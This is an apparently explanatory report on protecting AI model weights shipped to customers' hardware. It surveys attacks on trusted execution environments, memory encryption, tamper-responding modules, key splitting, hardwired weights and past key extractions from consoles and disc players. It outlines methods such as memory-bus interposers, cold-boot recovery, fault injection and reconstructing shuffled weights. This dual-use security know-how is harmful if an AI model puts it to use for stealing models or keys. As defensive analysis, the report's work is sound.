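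Skyfall, published in the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data left in the processor's cache when a virtual machine fails to start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, though they had changed the test machine's software to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They argue that a real attacker could reach the same point by stepping through the program. Skyfall does not forge proofs of a machine's state, but a content key passes through the same registers.

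| Attack | Date | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000, access to DDR4 memory | Intel's report-signing key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50, access to DDR4 memory | Reading and writing protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000, access to DDR5 memory | Intel's certification key for one chip |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Control of a Milan server and its firmware | AMD's root seed for one chip |
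| DDRop | September 2026 | $159, brief access to DDR5 memory | False measurement in a valid report |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, an attached device | False measurement in a valid report |

All but Mior and BadFuse involve touching the memory bus.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD responded to the interposer attacks by pointing to their threat models. Intel says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it disclosed this in 2021, and it planned no formal vulnerability notice. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change its memory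 encryption with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. AMD hasn't been entirely consistent. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD fixed in December 2025 even though it requires physical access and lies outside the threat model.

Critics think that excluding physical access undermines the purpose of the technology. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes a security veteran named Moore, who was surprised that vendors would do this "when it's the entire point". Whether Moore is right depends on where the machine is.

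In a large cloud data centre, the vendors' position is mostly reasonable. The Ritual essay describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and an attacker would have to install an interposer on a live server without being noticed. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the remaining routes of attack as insiders, tampering during shipping, and access compelled by a government. A developer might accept those risks.

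However, the vendors' exclusion covers physical attacks on the machine that holds the secret, and a forger doesn't need to attack that machine. The attacker can extract a key from a processor at home and use it to request weights that the developer meant to release only inside the cloud. Guards at the data centre don't help if the broker accepts chips from outside it. The exclusion also doesn't cover Mior, BadFuse and Skyfall, which work through software.

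A customer who hosts the hardware can carry out the 15-minute TEE.fail attack on a quiet weekend. The developer has to rely on contracts, inspections and locked racks. These may well be enough if the customer is a bank, which has a lot to lose if someone finds an interposer.

Consumer and edge devices mostly use other chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of laptops and phones needn't worry about DDRop, meaning that the owners' own data is safe from strangers. When the suspected thief is the owner, a chip maker's security guarantee that excludes physical attacks gives the developer almost no assurance.

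### Encryption that doesn't repeat

The direct fix is to make the ciphertext change every time the processor writes, even when the data stays the same. Intel's original SGX for desktop and laptop processors resisted the kind of attack that later worked on servers because it mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption and also detected stale data.

That protection takes extra memory and time. If the processor keeps a seven-byte counter for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory needs about 17 billion counters, which take up 120 gigabytes. They don't fit on the chip, and an attacker who could restore old counters along with old data would defeat the scheme. The processor therefore has to protect the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top stays on the chip. If each entry covers eight below it, the tree needs eight levels for 512 megabytes and twelve for a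 terabyte. A read may have to check several levels before the program can trust the data.

Chuang and colleagues describe the change to repeating encryption as a trade-off for raising the supported memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that Intel discontinued the older design partly for performance reasons. Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon. Software can hide the repetition in its own data by adding random values before each write, but this is likely to add a lot of overhead, and developers have to do it for every sensitive calculation.

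Intel's newer server processors have an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, in which the attacker substitutes data from elsewhere. It doesn't stop an observer from noticing when encrypted data repeats. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it blocks tampering with other customers' virtual machines but still lets attackers forge the measurement of their own virtual machines, which is what matters for a key broker.

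### Lists of approved chips and proof of location

Until the hardware changes, the practical defence is a list of approved chips. It still works if an attacker steals a signing key from an unlisted chip, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one processor's identifier. The attacker can sign any measurement with the stolen key, but can't make it appear to come from a listed chip.

A developer that ships servers to ten banks can keep such a list by hand, recording the identifiers before delivery. It should buy the servers new, since a previous owner might already have extracted the key. Intel offers a factory reset that gives a used machine a new identity, but the seed in an AMD chip's fuses is permanent.

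Lists are harder to keep for rented machines because the cloud company decides which server runs the job, so the developer needs someone to vouch for the location. Microsoft's cloud adds a signature showing that a virtual machine is running there. According to the Ritual essay, Google's cloud did not do this for ordinary confidential virtual machines when the essay appeared, although work was under way. Google publishes its start-up firmware, so someone could run it in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

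Attackers can also exploit the lack of a location check without stealing a key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised machine running identical software. None of the seven ways they tested of tying the report to the connection prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Meta's private processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

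Several schemes now supply the missing statement:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-specific signing keys | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD only, and meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations that inspect machines and vote | Slow and costly for each machine |
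| Security chip on the host | The cloud company | 300 to 550 milliseconds per check, and another chip to trust |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Depends on that organisation's honesty and guards |

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, designed TEE Anchor to work with Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation reads each machine's chip identifier from a verified report or certificate and signs it with the organisation's own key. The broker checks the normal attestation, then checks that its chip identifier matches one the organisation has signed. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, and every operation in the prototype finished within roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed. An organisation can revoke the certificate of a machine it sells or finds compromised without waiting for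 the chip maker.

Blockchain projects had often let anyone join if their machine attested correctly. The Ritual essay found that every network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already had further admission checks or added them.

These schemes all exclude strangers, but they give a developer releasing weights much less protection against the organisation that signs. Sakurai's threat model leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, which is reasonable when a cloud company vouches for its data centre. If a bank signs for its own servers, the signature proves that the request came from those servers, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust the bank's staff with physical access to them. For a model in a million cars, the list would contain a million chips, each held by a different owner.

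## Keeping the key and the decrypted weights inside one sealed boundary

Even if a chip keeps its content key secret, an attacker can still steal the model, because the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs. Engineers have therefore shrunk the space where decrypted weights exist, from the machine's main memory to a protected area of the processor, a single chip, or a sealed box that erases its secrets when somebody opens it.

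### Reading a model out of shared memory

On phones and small AI boards such as NVIDIA's Jetson, the main processor and the AI accelerator share one set of memory chips, whereas a desktop graphics card has its own memory. *Tessera*, a paper by Animan Naskar of the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar, shows that a program with administrator rights can read model weights from this shared memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier. Naskar loaded three small models, the image classifiers ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and the language model DistilBERT-Tiny. The program used the graphics driver's standard interface to find the weights' physical addresses, then read those addresses through /dev/mem, a file through which Linux gives access to the machine's memory. Every byte of all three models matched the originals.

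The attack used no security flaw. Encrypting the model files would not have helped, because the software would have decrypted them before the attack took place. A maker can leave /dev/mem out of its product, which stops this program but not an attacker who can replace the operating system's kernel.

An attacker without administrator rights can attack the memory chips directly. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered disk keys from chilled memory. They found that chips at −50°C lost less than 1% of their bits after ten minutes without power, which leaves time to move a memory module to another computer. The researchers could also repair a partly decayed AES key using the round keys, which are derived from it and which software stores beside it. Decrypted weights are exposed in the same way for as long as the model is running, because they stay in memory.

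### Decrypting on the way into the chip

Naskar's proposed remedy keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory. A small circuit on the path to the accelerator decrypts each 64-byte piece as it arrives and passes it to memory on the accelerator chip. A hardware filter stops the main processor and other devices from reading that on-chip memory, which holds only the weights currently in use. If the operating system interrupts the model to run something else, the hardware first wipes the on-chip memory, which would take less than 10 microseconds.

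The circuit uses AES in counter mode, which encrypts a counter to produce a keystream and XORs the keystream with the data. Each piece's counter comes from its address, so the circuit can compute the keystream while fetching the data. On the Xavier, AES took 16.8 nanoseconds and a memory fetch took 43.2. A circuit that waited for the data before starting AES would reach 43.2 / (43.2 + 16.8), or 72%, of the memory's full speed. When the two run in parallel, only the final XOR adds time, and *Tessera* reports a loss of 1.6%.

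That figure is a projection. Nobody has built the chip, and Naskar used timings of AES software and memory on existing processors as stand-ins. *Tessera* also claims an advantage of up to 32 times over encryption that works in 4,096-byte pages, which must fetch a whole page to use a 128-byte piece. The comparison is unfair to AMD's and Intel's memory encryption, which Naskar puts in this class, because they switch encryption on or off page by page but decrypt much smaller units.

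Taking the counter from the address also keeps pieces from sharing a keystream. If they shared one, XORing two encrypted pieces would cancel it and leave the XOR of the two original pieces. Neural network weights often contain runs of zeros, and if one piece is all zeros, the result is the other piece in full.

The published formula needs a correction here because it supplies only one AES input for each 64-byte piece. It fills AES's 128-bit input by joining a 96-bit number for the model to a 32-bit number for the piece. AES yields only 16 bytes per input, so each piece needs four different inputs. An engine that got the other three by counting upwards from the first would reuse keystream in neighbouring pieces. Using two of the 32 bits for the position within the piece would fix this, but it would lower the largest possible model from 256 to 64 gibibytes. The developer would also have to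 know in advance which physical addresses the model will occupy, or the device would have to re-encrypt the weights while loading them.

Naskar's main worry is that the design doesn't detect altered data. An attacker who can write to the memory chips can flip chosen bits of the weights, which might make a car's vision model misread a sign. The weakness may also threaten secrecy, because an attacker could flip encrypted bits, watch the model's outputs and work out the weights, as Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*. For example, flipping the sign bit of a weight w changes the sum it feeds by 2wx, where x is the input. An attacker who knows x and can infer the change from the output can solve for w. Integrity tags would prevent this, but the 1.6% doesn't include the extra memory and time they need.

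The content key reaches the circuit encrypted under the device's public key, and the matching private key is stored in the chip's fuses. *Tessera* therefore moves the secret that needs protecting from the memory chips, which an attacker can reach with a soldering iron, to the processor. Its threat model excludes opening the chip and fault injection, the methods that worked against the RP2350.

### Running the whole model in a protected area

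Many phones and edge devices already have a protected area in the processor. Arm's TrustZone splits the machine into a normal world, which runs Linux or Android, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world can't read. Vandenberghe and colleagues ran models in the secure world of a Jetson AGX Orin. The developer burns a key into fuses that only the secure world can read. A program in the secure world derives an AES-128 key from the fused key, checks the model's signature, then decrypts and runs the model. Unlike attested key release, this works without a network connection.

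The secure world's small operating system lacks many functions that AI software relies on, so the team compiled the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and ran it with a compact runtime. MobileNetV2 ran 5.6% slower in the secure world than with the same runtime on Linux. Both versions took about twice as long as one compiled directly for Linux, so most of the slowdown came from the portable format rather than the protection.

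Size is a bigger obstacle. MobileNetV2 is only 14 megabytes, but a version compiled directly for the secure world was too large for the secure world's operating system to load. The version that did run used a single processor thread and no GPU. A two-gigabyte language model is more than a hundred times larger than MobileNetV2, and reserving memory for it would take a quarter of an 8-gigabyte phone's total. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude physical attacks. TrustZone controls which software may read the secure memory but does not encrypt it, so someone who taps the memory chips could read the weights unless the device maker adds encryption.

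In data centres, the accelerator can be the protected area. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, modified the firmware of a Huawei AI accelerator so that its security does not depend on the host computer. The accelerator receives the encrypted model, removes the host's access to accelerator memory, and only then decrypts the model. It also checks the list of operations before starting, because a malicious host could otherwise insert a command that copies the weights out. The protection added 0.91% to the running time of a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028% for one with 8 billion. This is simpler than combining a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, because a developer has to trust one chip instead of two. However, the decrypted weights remain in the accelerator's memory throughout, and the threat model excludes side channels.

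### Shuffled weights in GPU memory

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report in *CLOAKLM* that NVIDIA's confidential mode likewise controls who may read the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. They worry that other tenants, machines and devices in the same data centre could reach this memory by another route. One earlier attack did so with a modified driver on a neighbouring computer, using idle time on the connection to the GPU.

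AI software usually loads a model's layers in order into one long stretch of memory, so a raw copy is easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages across the GPU's memory. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it reduced the contiguous share of the layout from 91% to 2%. An attacker who tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer rebuilt 11 gigabytes of unprotected weights in about eight hours, but the same method failed on 64 megabytes protected by CloakLM. The shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU and doesn't measurably slow the model.

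CloakLM also fills the GPU connection with dummy traffic, so copying 48 gigabytes takes over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. This slows loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 18 minutes for the terabyte model.

CloakLM's secret is the order of the pages, which the host computer keeps in the tables that translate program addresses into physical ones. Jain and colleagues say that an attacker who can read those tables defeats the scheme, and they describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A customer running the model on its own premises owns the host and can read the tables, so CloakLM does not protect the developer there. It can help in a rented data centre, where the developer controls the host and the attacker is another tenant.

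Even against the neighbour, the shuffle is much weaker than its number of arrangements suggests. An 8-billion-parameter model fills roughly 8,000 pages, which have more than 2^80,000 possible orders. But each page contains a million readable weights, so an attacker can try to place the pages one at a time. If the model is a further-trained version of a public one, the attacker can compare every stolen page with every page of the public model. A computer would finish those 64 million comparisons in seconds by sampling a thousand weights for each. The row-matching attack on scrambled weights also relied on the resemblance between a further-trained model and its public original. For a model trained from scratch, the attacker would have to use subtler clues, such as the typical size of the numbers in each layer.

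### Boxes that erase their keys

Banks have long kept their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small computers in cases that are hard to open. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists IBM's 4758, which went on sale in 1998, as a module that could run arbitrary programs inside an enclosure that responds to tampering. The 4758 reached Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment.

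In the module Anderson describes, a flexible sheet with fine zigzag conductors wraps the electronics on every side. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so an attacker who scrapes the resin away has trouble finding the conductors, let alone bridging them with a wire. A battery-powered circuit monitors the sheet continuously. The module keeps the root key in battery-powered memory instead of in fuses. If a drill breaks a conductor, the circuit erases the key, so an attacker cannot then read it with an ion beam.

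Other safeguards protect the erasure itself. Memory fades more slowly when it is cold, so a thief might freeze the module before cutting into it. The module therefore erases its key when the temperature drops too far. X-rays can make memory cells hold on to their contents, so it also has a radiation sensor. Cells that store the same bit for years can retain a trace of it, so the module regularly moves its keys around.

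The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating that shows signs of tampering, such as broken seals |
| 3 | A strong case, erasure of keys when someone opens a cover, and protection from or testing at abnormal voltages and temperatures |
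| 4 | Sensors on every side that trigger erasure, plus protection against fault injection and abnormal conditions |

The difference between the top two levels matters to a developer because a Level 3 module is required to erase its keys only when someone opens a door or removable cover, not when someone drills a hole elsewhere.

The best-known attacks on sealed devices bypassed the sensors. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge extracted strong encryption keys from a 4758 running IBM's banking software. An insider with permission to load parts of keys could use a sequence of legitimate commands to create a weaker key that the module accepted. Bond and Clayton broke the weaker key in about two days with a $995 circuit board, then had the module export its strong keys encrypted under the weaker one. IBM later corrected the software. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune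 of Ledger found flaws in another maker's module that let them take it over without logging in, copy its secrets and install altered firmware.

A failure in card payment terminals is a closer parallel to the case of a shipped model. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed in 2008 that certified terminals could leak customers' card details and PINs. Sensors guarded the bank's keys, but the card data travelled over a wire outside the protected area, and on one terminal an attacker could tap that wire with a bent paperclip.

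Few breaks of a complete Level 4 envelope have been published. This is moderately good evidence that the envelope is hard to break, since the modules have protected bank secrets for decades. However, the modules are expensive, few independent researchers buy them, and an intelligence agency that could open one would not publish the method.

A module that held a model would also have to destroy the readable weights, and cutting the power isn't enough because data in memory fades slowly. Overwriting 95 gibibytes at 1.5 terabytes a second takes about 70 milliseconds. A 600-watt GPU would need about 40 joules of stored energy to do this, which is practical if the GPU still works after the intrusion. Keeping the weights encrypted in memory, as Tessera does, leaves only 32 bytes and a little on-chip memory to erase.

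### Splitting the key between two places

A stolen machine is less useful if part of its key is somewhere else. The US National Security Agency used this idea in secure telephones for officials in the 1980s. Each user carried a crypto ignition key, a plastic key with a 64-kilobit memory chip inside, and turned it in a slot on the phone. The phone stored its secrets encrypted and could decrypt them only by combining information on the plastic key with information in the phone, so a thief who took just one of the two could not make a secure call.

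If a key is split into XOR pieces, losing any one piece makes the key unrecoverable. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

y = 7 + 4x

with arithmetic that wraps around at 11. The three people receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. Someone with only the first point learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that fits. A real system wraps around at a prime number larger than 2^256, and uses a curve instead of a line when three or more people must cooperate.

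For a shipped model, the developer could keep one piece of the key in the server and give another to an employee who visits the bank whenever the server restarts. A burglar who steals the server then gets the encrypted weights and only one piece of the key. If the bank's own staff hold both pieces, splitting the key still protects the bank against burglars, but it doesn't protect the developer against the bank.

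Splitting the key stops helping once the model starts, because the machine has to combine the pieces to decrypt the weights. From then on, an attacker can read the key or the weights from memory. Removing the plastic key helps only if the machine also erases the combined key and the decrypted weights. Multi-party computation would avoid combining the pieces by computing with them separately, but it is far too slow for large models.

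Splitting is more useful at the developer's end, where it guards against a corrupt key administrator, a threat that NVIDIA's design leaves out of scope. If three of five employees must approve a new machine, one bribed employee can't release the content key alone. This also suits a site without an outside connection, where the developer could require one of its own people to take part in every policy change.

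### A sealed device that only runs the model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the weights and all the computation inside one tamper-resistant device, called a secure weight module. The device would accept a request and return the model's answer, with no command for reading the weights. It would contain no operating system, hypervisor or driver, only circuits that perform the operations a language model needs. Confidential computing, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in one of them can expose the weights.

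The fourth chapter of the agenda outlines the chip's internal design. The chip would divide its memory between a write-once store for weights and an area for requests, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways between the two would keep weight data from leaking into the second area. An independent circuit would check that the chip performs only valid operations. Since the design is much simpler than a general-purpose GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it follows its specification. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer could publish everything about the device except the keys.

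The device's answers still carry information out of the sealed boundary. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits. If a hidden flaw made the device output raw weights as tokens, leaking a terabyte would take about 470 billion tokens, or 18 months at 10,000 tokens a second. If the device returned a score for every word in the vocabulary, five million answers would be enough. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests.

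These measures make distillation harder but don't prevent it. In distillation, someone trains a second model to imitate the first from its answers. The agenda describes this as an open problem for many uses, and a sealed boundary can't solve it because customers must receive the answers they paid for.

Nobody has built a secure weight module. Existing security modules contain simple cryptographic chips, while a secure weight module would need something close to a full GPU in the same kind of enclosure. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the best-resourced states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and puts the complete device several years away. It notes that FIPS 140-3 was not written with such attackers explicitly in mind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a related enclosure for AI chips, to enforce agreed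 rules on their use.

Some of the necessary technology may already exist in secret. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo urges the American government to license or release its anti-tamper methods, some of which it has been reluctant to share. Nevo also says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined effort by the most capable states. Nevo is a senior author of the agenda as well, so the two proposals do not independently support each other.

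#### What the experts thought of it

The agenda is based on a workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing is fourth on its list of the most important priorities, and the module is eighth. The module had the ninth-highest score among 68 projects, but moved up one place because the organisers merged two higher-scoring projects into one entry. The ranking is less precise than it looks because the organisers converted marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. One participant raising a mark from 4 to 5 would add about 6 points to a project's average. Confidential computing scored 42.7 and the module 35.5, a gap of about one such change.

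The module did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the organisers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one. It scored 0.03, while the top ten projects scored between 0.48 and 2.29. Confidential computing scored even lower, at 0.02. Seven other experts, not the workshop participants, estimated the effort. Both projects rated high on importance, so their low scores mean that the estimated effort was large, that many others were already working on the problem, or both. A developer that worries only about dishonest customers could manage with a less ambitious module.

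### Heat, memory and repairs

The agenda sets a target of less than 10% performance loss and predicts that the chip design will be a bigger limit than the security features. It includes little about some practical difficulties of putting a powerful computer in a box that nobody may open.

Heat is one obstacle. A module that erases itself when someone drills in from any side needs a sensor sheet on every side, and the sheet is largely plastic, which conducts heat poorly. Suppose a 1,000-watt GPU has to send its heat through a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick over an area of 50 square centimetres. With a typical thermal conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the film alone makes the chip 67 degrees hotter. The same film would add less than 2 degrees for a 25-watt security card. Spreading the GPU's heat over ten times the area first would cut the increase to about 7 degrees, but this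 requires a larger box. Running cooling pipes through the wall avoids the film but creates openings that the sensors have to cover in some other way.

The terabyte model also won't fit in one GPU. The weights alone would fill ten GPUs with 95 gibibytes of memory each. The designer can seal all the GPUs in one large box, or seal each in its own box and encrypt the traffic between them. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack already encrypts such traffic.

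The boundary can be smaller if the memory stays outside it. The figures in *Tessera* suggest that GPU memory could be encrypted without slowing every access prohibitively, contrary to what Jain and colleagues think. Naskar estimates that a decryption engine for 22.4 gigabytes a second would need 0.04 square millimetres and 90 milliwatts. Scaled up to 8 terabytes a second, about what a leading data-centre GPU reads, it would need about 14 square millimetres and 32 watts, a few per cent of the chip. Checking integrity would add to this, and nobody has tested the design in silicon.

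Sealing the box also makes repairs harder. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a box of eight has a 34% chance of losing at least one. A technician can swap the card in an ordinary server, but opening a sealed module destroys the root key, so the whole box goes back to the factory, or carries on with seven GPUs if the designer planned for it. False alarms do less harm than they do for a bank, because the encrypted weights are still outside and the developer can issue the content key again. But if the module has also erased the key that identifies it, the developer can no longer tell it from a fake.

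The sensors protect the module only once someone has sealed and activated it. An attacker who alters a chip before then, at the factory or in shipping, has a compromised component inside the boundary. Nevo proposes tracking components from manufacture to deployment, including along shipping routes. Gekker and colleagues point out that someone also has to create the module's keys, which the chip maker does in today's trusted execution environments. A government that doesn't trust an American chip maker would want the keys created another way.

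### Weights built into the chip

A developer could avoid the key altogether by building the weights into the chip's circuits. There is then no file to decrypt, the weights don't cross a memory bus, and software can't read them out because they exist only as a pattern of wires. The customer also can't train away the model's refusals, because the weights can't change.

The obvious objection to hardwiring the weights is cost. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that a straightforward design for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, would need 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, about four wafers, and more than 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's layers. The paper proposes a more compact design that encodes each weight by where a wire ends. Four-bit weights have only 16 possible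 values, so the chip can route all the inputs that share a weight value to one place, add them up there, and multiply only 16 times.

A chip like this becomes obsolete when its model does. *Exstill* (2026) gives that as the reason for a compromise that fixes the model's architecture in silicon but loads the weights, so a new model with the same architecture needs no new chip. However, a developer who wants to protect the weights then faces the problem of storing a key again, because the chip needs one to decrypt the weights it loads.

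Wiring the weights into the chip doesn't protect them from an attacker with a laboratory. According to the abstract of a talk at Security BSides Las Vegas (2025), an adversary with enough time to image a chip can recover its design. Hobbyists already read old game programs out of mask ROM this way. The simple design covers 176,000 square millimetres, so imaging one layer at 10 nanometres per pixel would produce 1.8 × 10^15 pixels. At 100 million pixels a second, one electron microscope would take nearly seven months, and ten would take about three weeks. The compact design has less area to image but more complicated wiring to trace. With either design, the attacker has to do this only once, since every chip contains the same weights.

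A thief who doesn't want to modify the model can steal the chip instead of extracting the weights in a laboratory. Unless the maker adds a lock, which again needs a key, the chip will run the model for anyone who connects it to power, and the developer can't revoke access.

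## What the record of extracted keys shows

Nobody knows how long a sealed module would protect a large model's key. Companies that sell films and game consoles have shipped encrypted content together with the means to decrypt it since the 1990s, and hobbyists, students and rival companies have extracted many of the keys. Researchers have since done the same to AI models in cars and phones.

### Nine cases

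CSS encrypts the films on DVDs, and AACS does the same for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. HDCP encrypts the video signal between a player and a screen. Widevine is Google's copy protection for streamed video, and its lowest level, L3, runs entirely in software. The table lists the years from first sale to the first public extraction. For HDCP, the starting point is February 2000, the date of Intel's published specification, *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000).

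| Case | Where the key was | Design public? | Years | Who extracted it | What failed | What the owner could still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox | Support chip | No | ½ | Graduate student | Unencrypted link between chips | The chip in new consoles |
| AACS | Player software | Yes | Under 1 | Hobbyists, then a company | Keys readable in the player program | Keys on new discs |
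| DVD's CSS | Every player | No | 3 | Norwegian hackers | One player's exposed key, then the cipher | Keys on new discs, to little effect |
| PlayStation 3 | Sony's offices | No | 4 | Hobbyists | Signatures that reused a secret number | Keys for new software |
| Tesla Autopilot, third generation | Processor | No | 4 | University researchers | Check on start-up software | Keys for later downloads |
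| PlayStation 5 | Processor | No | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | The chip in new consoles |
| Widevine L3 | Software | No | Several | Lone researcher | White-box cipher | The software and its keys |
| HDCP | Every player and screen | Mostly | 10 | Unknown | Method of generating keys | Almost nothing |
| Xbox One | Processor | In outline | 12 | Lone researcher | Start-up code, under voltage faults | Nothing on the original consoles |

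The PlayStation 5 row is the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes the leak, which became public on 31 December 2025, as alleged, and Sony had not commented. If the keys are genuine, Sony can change them only in chips it hasn't made yet, because they are burned into the processor. Hackers could use them to decrypt the console's start-up software and look for flaws in it, but they would still have to get past other defences to run their own software. A model thief would not need that last step, because decrypting the weights is the whole aim.

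Widevine L3 relied on white-box cryptography. In 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had extracted its key by introducing errors into the cipher while it ran and comparing the faulty results with correct ones. Google can replace the software and its keys through an update. Streaming services also tend to send L3 devices only lower-resolution video, which keeps the best copies off the devices with the weakest protection. A model developer can similarly limit what a stolen key exposes by shipping only small models to phones.

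### AACS and the keys it could replace

AACS had the best plan for recovering from a leak. Posts from 2007 on a Princeton University technology policy blog, the first by Princeton CITP, describe how it worked. Each player had secret device keys, from which it calculated processing keys. Each film had its own title key, and the disc carried several copies of that key, each encrypted with a different processing key. When a player's keys leaked, disc makers could omit from new discs any copies that player could decrypt.

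The published specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), arranges the keys in a tree so that excluding players from a disc takes little space. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies, however many players exist, so excluding a thousand takes at most 1,999.

The first discs went on sale in 2006, and by the end of the year people were extracting title keys from player software. Each title key opened only one film. In February 2007, a Doom9 forum member known as Arnezami extracted a processing key. Because of a quirk in how disc makers had chosen the keys, it apparently opened every disc on the market. The first leaked device keys appeared the same month.

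The licence promised player manufacturers 90 days' notice before anyone excluded their keys, so the first discs without the leaked keys were due on 22 May. These discs worked as intended, but Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that five days before they went on sale, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until disc makers had excluded all the known ones. The disc makers then had to wait another 90 days to exclude the new key, so an attacker with four spare keys could keep copying new discs for about a year.

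AACS could at least protect films that hadn't come out yet. A studio releases films every month, so that was worth a lot.

### The first Xbox

Microsoft began selling the Xbox in November 2001. By May 2002, Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, had extracted the key that the console's security depended on, as he describes in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002).

The console started from a secret 512-byte program inside one of its support chips. The program contained a 128-bit key and used it to decrypt the next piece of software, which was in an ordinary flash chip. Microsoft had also put decoy start-up code in the flash chip, with a plausible but wrong decryption method and wrong keys. Huang studied the decoy first and got only noise. Then he noticed that overwriting the flash location where the processor should have started made no difference, so the real code was somewhere else.

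Huang decided against opening the support chip, because that would have needed an electron microscope. But the chip had to send its secret program to the processor, and it did so unencrypted. Microsoft had relied on the connection being too fast to record. A commercial analyser for it cost over $25,000, so he designed a small circuit board, soldered it to the connection's ten signal lines and recorded them with a programmable chip he had from his thesis work. The recording didn't include addresses, so he couldn't tell which bytes were the key. He tried every run of 16 bytes until the decrypted output stopped looking random. The same sliding search also finds keys hidden in files. The work took three weeks of his spare time, and each board cost about $50.

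All Xboxes contained the same secret, so Huang needed to extract it from only one console. The cipher was also symmetric, so anyone who could decrypt the start-up software could encrypt a replacement that the console would accept. The console checked only for a fixed 32-bit number near the end of the software. Huang recommended a digital signature instead, since a console can check one without holding any secret.

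Another hacker found a way to run code on the console without the hidden key. The first commands the secret program read were stored unencrypted in the flash chip. Altering them made the program quit before it decrypted anything, and the console then ran whatever code the hacker had put in the chip.

Microsoft also gave people more reasons to attack the Xbox than it needed to. According to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005), Microsoft used a single security system to keep out Linux, amateur software and copied games, so people who only wanted to run Linux had to break the same protection that stopped piracy. The Linux programmers interested in CSS likewise wanted to play DVDs they had bought, according to Widescreen Review.

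### The Xbox One

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up code for twelve years. Microsoft made part of the design public in 2019, when its engineer Tony Chen gave a long talk on how his team had secured the console, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026).

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the console's defences. A separate security processor starts first, from about 19 kilobytes of permanent code that Microsoft reviewed heavily. It checks two kinds of signature on the next program, confines its own code to approved areas of memory and adds random delays to stop attackers from timing their faults. Microsoft also disabled the debugging connections.

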